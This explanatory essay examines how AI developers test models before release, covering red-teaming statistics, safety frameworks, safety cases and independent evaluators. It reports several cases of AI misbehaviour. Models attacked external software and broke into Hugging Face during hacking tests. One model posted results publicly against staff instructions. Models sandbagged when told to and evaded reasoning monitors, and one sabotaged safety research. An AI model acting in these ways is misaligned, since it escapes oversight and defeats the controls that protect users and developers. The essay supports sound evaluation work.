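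Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. When UK AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated hacking challenges, the model attacked external software projects in 60 of 499 runs whose instructions did not mention internet access. It often considered that the environment might be fake, and sometimes it correctly spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the result is weaker evidence of how it would treat real systems. UK AISI did not yet know how much these suspicions influenced the model, and noted that other companies' models had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

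### Which tests does this weaken most?

Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in real use. In their hypothetical example, a model schemes in 5 per cent of test runs, and the developer will accept up to 10 per cent in use. If the model schemes 20 percentage points less often when the setting looks like a test, its rate in real use is 25 per cent, which exceeds the developer's limit even though the model appeared to pass.

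Tests of how a model chooses to behave are therefore the most vulnerable to this problem, particularly tests for deception or sabotage, because a model that wanted to deceive its developer would have most reason to hide that from testers. Repeating the same test doesn't solve this. In one of Apollo's simulations, GPT-6 Astra produced no false data labels in 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm such labels would do. The rule of three puts the upper limit on the rate of false labelling at 0.015 per cent, but only for runs like those in that simulation. Apollo concluded that, given the model's awareness of being tested and the short testing period, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

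OpenAI, however, replayed more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff and found 53 per cent fewer serious problems with GPT-6 Astra than with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When it dropped every case in which either model mentioned being tested, the reduction was about 57 per cent. Suspicions that the models mentioned therefore don't explain the improvement, though suspicions they didn't mention still could. Realistic tasks reduce this problem, and Anthropic found the least awareness in tests derived from real coding sessions. But some dangerous situations are so unusual that a model might suspect a test even if they were real.

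A model can sandbag a capability evaluation, meaning that it deliberately does worse than it can. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to sandbag on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if the model tried to sandbag covertly. The experiment shows that the model can sandbag when told to, but provides no evidence that it does so unprompted. Still, the result makes a low score weaker evidence that a model lacks a dangerous skill, and such evidence can determine how strong the model's safeguards need to be.

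Robustness tests are less affected by a model behaving differently under test when a separate classifier does the blocking, because the classifier applies the same rules to a tester and a criminal who send the same request. But the model might still refuse more often when a prompt looks like a test, and Fable 5's first-stage probe reads the model's internal activity, which could also differ in that case.

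Any of these doubts can undermine a null result, but a successful attack is still evidence that such an attack is possible under the conditions of the test.

### When does failure show that attacks are costly?

Defenders of red-teaming have a good reply to the statistical objections, which is that nobody needs to prove a jailbreak is impossible. If skilled testers with excellent access work hard and fail, most criminals will probably fail too, or give up and look for an easier target. Anthropic relied on this kind of evidence when it relaunched Fable 5, reporting that CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

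The rule of three can put a number on this reply. If 1,000 hours of expert work produce no universal jailbreak, the rule gives an upper bound of 3 finds per 1,000 hours, so a similar expert would need at least 333 hours on average to find one. At an assumed $200 an hour, that is about $67,000. A lucky attacker could pay much less, since at 3 finds per 1,000 hours they would have a 5 per cent chance of success within the first 17 hours.

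Testers' failure to find a way through shows that an attack is hard only if they attacked the released system, or one shown to respond similarly, and were at least as skilled and well equipped as the attackers in the threat model. They also need enough time to adapt their methods, and they should report partial progress, since a team that is one step from success has not shown that success is hard. Even then, the difficulty protects the public only while each attacker has to overcome it independently. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can use it with almost no effort until the developer blocks it.

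None of the tests in Fable 5's system card meets all of these conditions. UK AISI's came closest, but the institute ran out of time while its attack was still improving.

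## How do test results turn into a decision to release?

Anthropic decided to release Fable 5 without a final result from UK AISI. A safety framework should make such decisions easier by settling in advance which test results require which safeguards and who makes the final decision. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), twelve companies published frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, and new laws increasingly use these documents to hold companies to account.

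The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual sequence. The developer measures what a model can do and compares the result with a threshold. If the model crosses it, the developer adds safeguards, tests how well they work, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The publisher from the earlier examples might decide that a chatbot able to name the culprit in a hundred novels needs a classifier, and that the classifier is good enough if hired testers can't extract an ending within a week. Someone must still decide what to do if the testers extract only part of an ending in that time.

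### Thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of the three subjects it covers. It addresses severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Subject | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help in making known weapons | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole process without people |
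| Hacking | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |

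OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches High in biology or hacking. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

Most of the testing is automated. OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold, then tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best tools available. Even so, it treats the result as a lower limit on what people may eventually get the model to do. If the scores are inconclusive, the company can order a closer study, which may include red-teaming by experts or evaluation by outsiders.

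Anthropic's framework is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the company concluded that the underlying model could significantly help people with basic knowledge make chemical or biological weapons, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make new ones. Recent models score so highly on the formal biology tests that Anthropic now relies more on red-teaming, uplift trials and expert opinion. The policy's tests do not cover hacking, the subject of most of the attacks on Fable 5 described above. Anthropic rates hacking ability on a separate scale.

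Google DeepMind (2025) calls its main thresholds "critical capability levels" and reserves its strictest controls for threats at those levels. It starts applying protections before a model reaches those levels, and explicitly judges whether the risk is acceptable. In April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some subjects.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, finds that these frameworks have "weak teeth". Some lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits, or a clear statement of who decides.

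### Who decides?

Under OpenAI's rules, staff summarise the capability results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff write a second report on the safeguards. This describes how the model could cause severe harm, the protections against each kind of harm, how well they work and how much risk remains. OpenAI suggests supporting this report with evidence such as how much effort red-teamers needed to succeed, bug bounty results, and how quickly the company fixes new jailbreaks.

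OpenAI's safety panel can recommend release, ask for more tests or propose stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can overrule the panel or decide without it. The board of directors can reverse that decision. The company's leadership also appoints the panel's members, for one-year terms.

The panel has to judge whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI gives no general figure for "sufficiently". Staff choose how to measure each safeguard and what mark it must reach as they prepare a launch. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that without a stated level of assurance, the document "isn't much of a commitment". A single figure for all launches would be hard to apply because the tests change. Anthropic's automated attacker, for example, had a different set of tasks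 by September. But a passing mark chosen shortly before launch is easier to loosen than one published a year earlier.

OpenAI wrote a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union. It applies to much smaller disasters, including single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI cannot release the model until it has added protection. If it accepts the risk, it must record its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they would no longer hold. A published universal jailbreak might be one such condition.

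### What if the evidence is incomplete?

OpenAI sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold because it can't rule out that it has. The most important case so far is GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that, based on early tests and expert opinion, it could no longer rule out that Astra had Critical hacking ability. It stopped all work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model wherever it could use tools.

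Firmer evidence followed within weeks. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, but it might have seen some of the answers in training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In separate tests led by experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, rates Astra as the company's first Critical model. OpenAI released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

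This was a difficult test of the framework. The 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It doesn't contain that standard, because OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level. In the end, the company worked out the protections while preparing Astra for release, and continued some smaller-scale work under the stricter controls.

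OpenAI could reasonably defend the engineering by arguing that those controls were the safeguards its rules called for, and that waiting for a revised document would have protected nobody. But a threshold gives outsiders little assurance if the company decides the consequences of crossing it only after a model has done so.

Anthropic takes a similar approach to uncertainty. It was not fully confident that the model behind Fable 5.1 was below the higher biology threshold, so it used strong biological safeguards anyway, and it did the same for hacking. Stronger safeguards block more harmless requests. This approach also makes the robustness tests more important, because if an uncertain capability result leads to the same safeguards as a positive one, the decision to release depends mostly on whether those safeguards work, which a few days of failed attacks can't establish.

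### Safety cases

One way to handle such evidence is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, with evidence for each step. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. Suppose the publisher claims that no impatient reader will get an ending out of its chatbot. It might support the claim with a test in which 50 people tried for an hour and failed. A safety case would also have to defend the unstated assumptions, for example that the 50 people were as skilled as real readers and that they attacked the same chatbot the publisher is about to release. That last assumption would be hard to defend using Fable 5's public bounty, because its participants attacked Opus 4.8.

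In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI called that an aspiration because each new level of ability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

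By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and divided a model's life into three stages: research, use by its own staff, and public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* requires a model to pass a review before it moves from one stage to the next. During research, the company relies mainly on isolating the model. During staff use, it tests the model's behaviour and monitors it closely. At release, it focuses mainly on protecting against misuse by the public.

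A safety case still needs reviewers who try to find flaws in it. Barrett (2026) describes an outside review of a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to scheme against its developers. Despite having only limited contact with the company, the reviewers found important weaknesses in the argument. A company that relies only on internal review may miss such weaknesses or find reasons to overlook them.

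### What can the company decide?

The decision to release is easiest when the developer judges that a model couldn't cause severe harm even without safeguards. OpenAI took this view of all its models, including o1, until April 2025. By 2026, the leading models were too capable for that argument, so developers had to choose how to limit them.

Anthropic made Fable 5 generally available with extra classifiers but limited Mythos 5 to vetted partners, as it had with the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Limiting access to vetted partners changes the evidence needed for a release decision. A robustness test measures how hard it is to get past a classifier, but it doesn't show whether a partner's employee will misuse the model or let someone steal a password.

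Developers can combine these options. OpenAI gave Astra to selected organisations first and promised it to paying users within days, according to Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later.

OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards. It then judged that the safeguards reduced the risk enough, although it expected them to interfere with legitimate work more than it would like.

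A pause goes further than delaying a launch because it also stops training or testing. In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while being tested for hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October.

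The two most drastic decisions of 2026 were pauses prompted by what models had done inside the company. The first followed the break-in and the early signs of Astra's hacking ability, and the second followed another escape. Pre-launch red-teaming can delay a release, but neither pause began with a red team getting past the safeguards of a model that was about to launch.

### How long is "several days"?

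Anthropic stated an unusually concrete expectation for Fable 5, that its safeguards should withstand several days of non-stop attack by leading experts. Time is a sensible measure because a longer attack takes more resources and gives the developer more chance to notice and respond. But Anthropic presented this as an expectation, and a rule for release would have to be more precise.

The rule would first have to define failure. The answers UK AISI obtained early on to single queries would count as failures under a strict definition, but not under one that requires a universal jailbreak.

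The test would also have to last long enough. UK AISI had two or three days, which is about the minimum that counts as "several days". Two ordinary working days also allow much less time for attacks than two days of non-stop effort.

Suppose expert teams need two days on average to break a set of safeguards, and their chance of succeeding in the next hour stays the same throughout. The share of teams that would still have found nothing after two and a half days is

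e^(−2.5/2) ≈ 0.29

Safeguards that last only two days on average would survive such a test 29 per cent of the time. By the rule of three, testers would need nine days of attack without a success to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that the safeguards last at least three days on average. Real teams learn as they go, so a first day without a success is even less reassuring.

Finally, a rule would have to state what happens if the test is unfinished or the safeguards fail. Anthropic has promised quick updates after a universal jailbreak is published, so safeguards that resist attacks for a few days could be enough. The company would be repairing them while most attackers were still working. But the promise helps less against a criminal who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret.

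A stricter version might have required tests lasting at least ten days, with no expert team getting Fable 5 to complete a long hacking task within five days. Anthropic would then have had to delay the launch or admit it was making an exception.

### Defence in depth

Developers can defend releasing a model with known weaknesses by pointing to their other safeguards. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* calls this "defense in depth" and says it creates safety through redundancy. An attacker who gets past the model's trained refusals still faces classifiers, and if they get past those too, they may trigger monitoring and lose their account.

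If three layers of safeguards each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. This is a strong reason not to cancel a launch over every flaw in a single layer. But if the same disguise fools several layers, more attacks succeed, up to one in ten if all three layers miss the same attacks. Testers have to attack the complete system to find out how much the misses overlap.

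Astra shows both the strength and the limits of the argument. In OpenAI's hacking jailbreak tests, the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves far fewer for the other layers to catch. But OpenAI does not say there what share of attacks got past every layer, which is the figure that matters most for release.

Another layer, monitoring, had become weaker. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and it can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to carry out sabotage. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen this when it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke security rules less often overall. Still, a monitor that misses more makes the remaining layers more important, even if the number of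 layers stays the same.

Banning an account when monitoring detects misuse can stop a long campaign, but it comes too late to take back an exploit the attacker already has. OpenAI's framework accepts a combination of protections, but also lets the company rely on one alone for a given threat if the evidence is good enough. So the number of protections matters less than whether at least one stops each kind of attack in time.

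### Marginal risk

Developers can also argue that a release adds little danger, known as marginal risk, because people can already get similar help elsewhere. If a criminal can download an unprotected model that writes equally good ransomware, strict safeguards on a new model will mostly inconvenience defenders.

Anthropic used a version of this argument when it concluded that Fable 5 gives hackers no advantage over Opus 4.8. But the company's automated attacker completed more than half of its tasks on Opus 4.8, so being no more dangerous than that model is a modest standard.

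OpenAI's rules allow it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must rigorously confirm the facts, conclude that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

These conditions prevent a simple race to the bottom but permit a slower one. Suppose ten successive releases each raise the yearly risk of a serious attack by 5 per cent compared with the world just before. Each developer can call its own contribution small, yet the yearly risk has risen by 63 per cent, since 1.05¹⁰ is about 1.63. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this problem by comparing a model's help with that of the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline doesn't rise when a careless competitor launches a model, but it can make a developer block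 information that any current model would provide.

The argument also depends on a difficult comparison. To know whether a competitor's safeguards are weaker, a company needs tests whose results are comparable across both models. It also has to assume that the competitor's model will stay available and unprotected. If the competitor repairs its safeguards a month later, the first company's weaker standard may become the main source of risk.

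### Do outside findings change what companies do?

These arguments would be easier to trust if companies visibly acted on bad results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for evidence that they do. Stephen Casper and three co-authors reviewed 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 findings about frontier models and classified 211 of them as adverse findings that might reveal a safety hazard under the developers' own frameworks.

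Of the 211 findings in the study, 179 met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of those 179 (86 per cent), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if it was a step such as changing the model, adding a safeguard or limiting access, and the company publicly linked it to the finding. Governments or other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

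The 86 per cent can include problems that companies fixed, so it isn't the share they ignored. A developer may fix a jailbreak quietly because a detailed announcement could help attackers, or it may have fixed the problem before the report came out. OpenAI's work with UK AISI did lead to changes in its products and classifiers. The study also covers evaluations in general, so it doesn't measure how often a bad result before launch changes a release decision.

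The result is still a problem for companies that cite outside testing as a reason to trust a launch. If a company doesn't publicly link a fix to a finding, outsiders can't tell whether it fixed the problem. The researchers compared AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal rules on how companies must respond to findings and how their fixes are checked. Under its framework, OpenAI commits to outside tests of its safeguards only when it decides that a launch warrants them and good testers are available.

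### Is launch too late?

A more basic objection is that launch is the wrong moment for the decision, because a company's staff use a model before the public does. Researchers may run it for weeks with access to valuable systems, sometimes with its safeguards off. If the main danger is that the model itself does something harmful, a test just before release comes too late.

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited use among staff, the model did things that existing tests had not caught. It was more persistent than earlier models and sometimes worked around restrictions that would have stopped them. In one case, it posted results on a public website after staff had told it to share them only within the company.

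OpenAI suspended access, turned the incidents into new tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions. When it replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. The ones they missed were all low-severity, and OpenAI restored limited access. The company presents this as a success for gradual release, which is fair, since few people had access and the monitoring revealed the problem. But the incidents also show that the tests before staff use were inadequate.

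Capability evaluations can themselves create danger because they often require a model without its usual safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the Hugging Face break-in happened while models had reduced safeguards for a full test of their hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what the model could do.

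Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during tests without the monitoring and classifiers that protect public versions. In the same article, Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI warns that published evaluations may not represent how companies use their models internally.

OpenAI's rules have always covered more than launch. The 2025 framework covers powerful agents that only staff use, and requires safeguards against a model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use if its hacking ability is rated High. After the break-in, OpenAI extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tool-using evaluations of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimated that the monitoring would use roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Astra also had to pass an alignment evaluation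 before staff could use it.

Some questions are still best answered at launch. OpenAI can identify and monitor its employees, but a public release gives the model to millions of strangers, including criminals with time to look for a jailbreak. Robustness tests like those Anthropic ran on Fable 5 address the risks of that wider access. They provide much less evidence about whether a model with its safeguards off will stay inside a test environment, which a company has to establish before red-teaming begins.

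## What do developers publish, and what can outsiders check?

Most of what the public knows about pre-launch testing comes from documents that developers write about their own models. A system card covers a single launch. In a periodic risk report, a company makes its case about how dangerous its models are as of a certain date, whether or not it is launching anything. Outside evaluators publish reports too, usually after the developer has checked them for confidential details. Few outsiders see the protocols, logs and internal drafts behind these documents.

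METR, the research group that examined Mythos 5, has described some of this unpublished material. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, it read a draft of an internal review and five passages missing from the public report, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

Readers without such access may have good reason to doubt a claim that turns out to be true. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was an internal survey about how people used Opus 4.6. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR still agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence,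 including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on what Anthropic presented.

METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published both its original review and an updated one, with a list of the differences. Otherwise, a reader of a corrected report might look for the miscounted answer, fail to find it, and conclude that METR had made a mistake.

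System cards need dated versions for the same reason. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifiers after publishing the June card, so anyone quoting it in the autumn may be describing outdated protections. A dated list of changes would let readers work out which version of the system each test result applies to.

### Checking a red-teaming claim

The table lists what a reader needs to know to judge a developer's claim that expert testers found no universal jailbreak. The examples come from the public record on Fable 5.

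| Detail | Why it matters | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system version | Failed attacks on one system may say little about another | Four of the eight groups of testers attacked only a variant of Opus 4.8 |
| Threat model | Safeguards that stop amateurs may not stop professionals | Anthropic expected the safeguards to withstand leading experts for several days |
| Testers' access | Real attackers may have better tools | Bounty participants had no API access and could not rewind a conversation |
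| Hours | Some jailbreaks take days to develop | Roughly 1,000 hours for the public bounty; no figure for ALICE |
| Number of attempts | It sets the upper bound on the success rate | About 100,000 in the public bounty and 2,000 in the private one |
| Judging rule | A strict judge finds fewer successes | Testers had to complete hacking tasks, though UK AISI also reported answers to single queries |
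| Failures found | Partial progress can warn of a later jailbreak | Two task-specific jailbreaks in the public bounty, a Firefox exploit, and UK AISI's partial success |
| Fixes made | A known weakness may still be open | Anthropic added a classifier before the relaunch |
| Retest | A repair may fail or cause a new weakness | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards; Anthropic's card does not mention a test of the Firefox jailbreak on Fable 5 |

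Outsiders can criticise Anthropic's tests so precisely because Anthropic supplied most of these details. The most serious gap is the missing retest of the Firefox jailbreak. OpenAI's jailbreak results for GPT-6 Astra omit the share of attacks that got past every layer of protection.

Outsiders can check some claims by attacking the public model themselves, as the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence did with Fable 5. But this doesn't let them repeat the public bounty, which used Opus 4.8 as a stand-in for Fable 5, or measure Fable 5's abilities without its safeguards.

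### What did Simula find?

Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian research centre, reviewed the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while the models were withdrawn. They compared it with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how open and checkable the documents were. They did not test the models.

Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Some depend on Anthropic's internal testing software or on private evaluation methods. Others need a very large amount of computing power, or settings that the public API doesn't offer. It found similar practices across the industry, so leaving out the details needed to reproduce a result isn't a sign that Anthropic in particular has something to hide.

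This criticism concerns benchmark scores, and red-teaming results are even harder to reproduce. Two skilled testers may try different ideas against the same classifier, and the developer may have fixed it by the time the second starts. A detailed record of the first test is therefore the best substitute for repeating it.

Simula also objected to how Anthropic presented bad news. UK AISI had found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, that is, to work against attempts to test its behaviour. The model and its safeguards had also become worse at handling self-harm risks and at blocking prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or file redirect the model. Anthropic reported these regressions under a reassuring headline. The reviewers called this the clearest sign that the company had presented the model as better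 than the evidence showed.

The complaint is fair, but the ratio alone doesn't show how worrying the rise is. A sevenfold rise could be from 0.1 to 0.7 per cent or from 10 to 70 per cent. The reviewers found the regressions in Anthropic's own document, and they found comparable ones in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A company that hid its bad results entirely would have escaped this criticism, so reviewers who want honest reporting should criticise omission more harshly than poor emphasis.

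Simula judged Anthropic more open than its rivals about how its models compared with others and about contamination, which occurs when a model has seen test questions during training. But Anthropic had stopped disclosing certain details about contaminated training data. It had also added a background measure that reduces the model's performance on advanced tasks without explicitly telling users. An outsider testing the public model might therefore see weakened performance without knowing it, and wrongly conclude that Anthropic had exaggerated the model's abilities.

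### Who pays the evaluators?

Reports from outside evaluators should help with these problems, but only if the evaluators are free to displease the company. In 2025, OpenAI offered all its outside evaluators compensation, either as money or as free use of its models, though some declined it. In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI promises that compensation never depends on the results. Under the contract excerpts published with it, however, evaluators needed OpenAI's written approval before they published anything, and both the output of unreleased models and the terms of the contract were confidential.

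Anthropic's most expensive arrangement is with the consulting firm Accenture, whose staff will work inside Anthropic to red-team new models, assess their alignment and test safeguards. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it would prefer pooled or government money (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it has both its fee and a wider business relationship to protect.

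A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should have expertise, hold no shares in the company they evaluate, and not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm that Anthropic pays for years of work does not seem to fully meet this standard. The $1 billion commitment makes the conflict of interest worse, because the more staff Accenture hires for the job, the more it would lose if the contract ended.

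METR takes no payment from Anthropic, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which developers charge for model use, for its 2026 study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used the tokens mainly to analyse data. The tokens are a small benefit compared with a salary, though METR still depends on Anthropic for access.

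Personal ties are harder to remove. A lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation after the investigation ended. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) also mentions an Anthropic employee who left for METR. Companies and safety officials reply that the research community is small and that people from frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models.

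METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) finds this unacceptable and argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

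METR has repeatedly said in its published reviews that Anthropic's arguments were weak, which is some evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to Anthropic. The objection that METR lacks authority is stronger. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners regulators place in large banks, but a bank can't remove its examiners because it dislikes their findings.

### Working inside the company

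Embedded evaluators work inside a company and can see more than a finished model. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes giving evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models during training, follow the decisions about them and speak to staff. No standards exist yet for what evaluators should see or how they should report it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development.

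Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that METR has employee-like access. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов (2026), *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, summarises the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model design. METR can publicly describe these redactions and say whether it finds them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

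OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. The programme that began in November is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, names four organisations, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes much of what OpenAI asked them to do:

- Apollo Research will investigate whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice. It has six people at OpenAI for four months.
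- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce will review the company's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work.

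The first assessments cover how models behave during training and internal use. None repeats the kind of test outside firms ran on Fable 5, in which people try to misuse a protected product. Accenture's work at Anthropic comes closer to that.

*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually complete terms for Transluce's access. Transluce will spend six weeks, starting in early December, with a handful of models and selected evaluations. It takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. Transluce can ask for more access, and will report what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It says the arrangement isn't comparable to employee-like access.

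NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to its employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't already approved. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

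Employees can tell an evaluator where to look. But Apollo can publish an engineer's remark that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, for example, only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, such as from logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This rule protects OpenAI against rumours, but it also lets the company block publication of a true account when no log exists.

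The agreements are still an improvement on the approval that OpenAI required in 2025. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work publicly as essential. Transluce has a similar right but can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, which outsiders know least about. OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication.

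### What do companies remove?

METR's study of Anthropic's research shows how much a redaction can matter. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August to late October, interviewing around fifteen people and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

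The public can read that conclusion but not most of the evidence. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this study, a broader right than the one it described on 15 October. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what is missing.

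Small differences in wording can also mislead. In its August risk report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which could describe a figure of 1.2 or one just below two. In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought that was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

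In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But it thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

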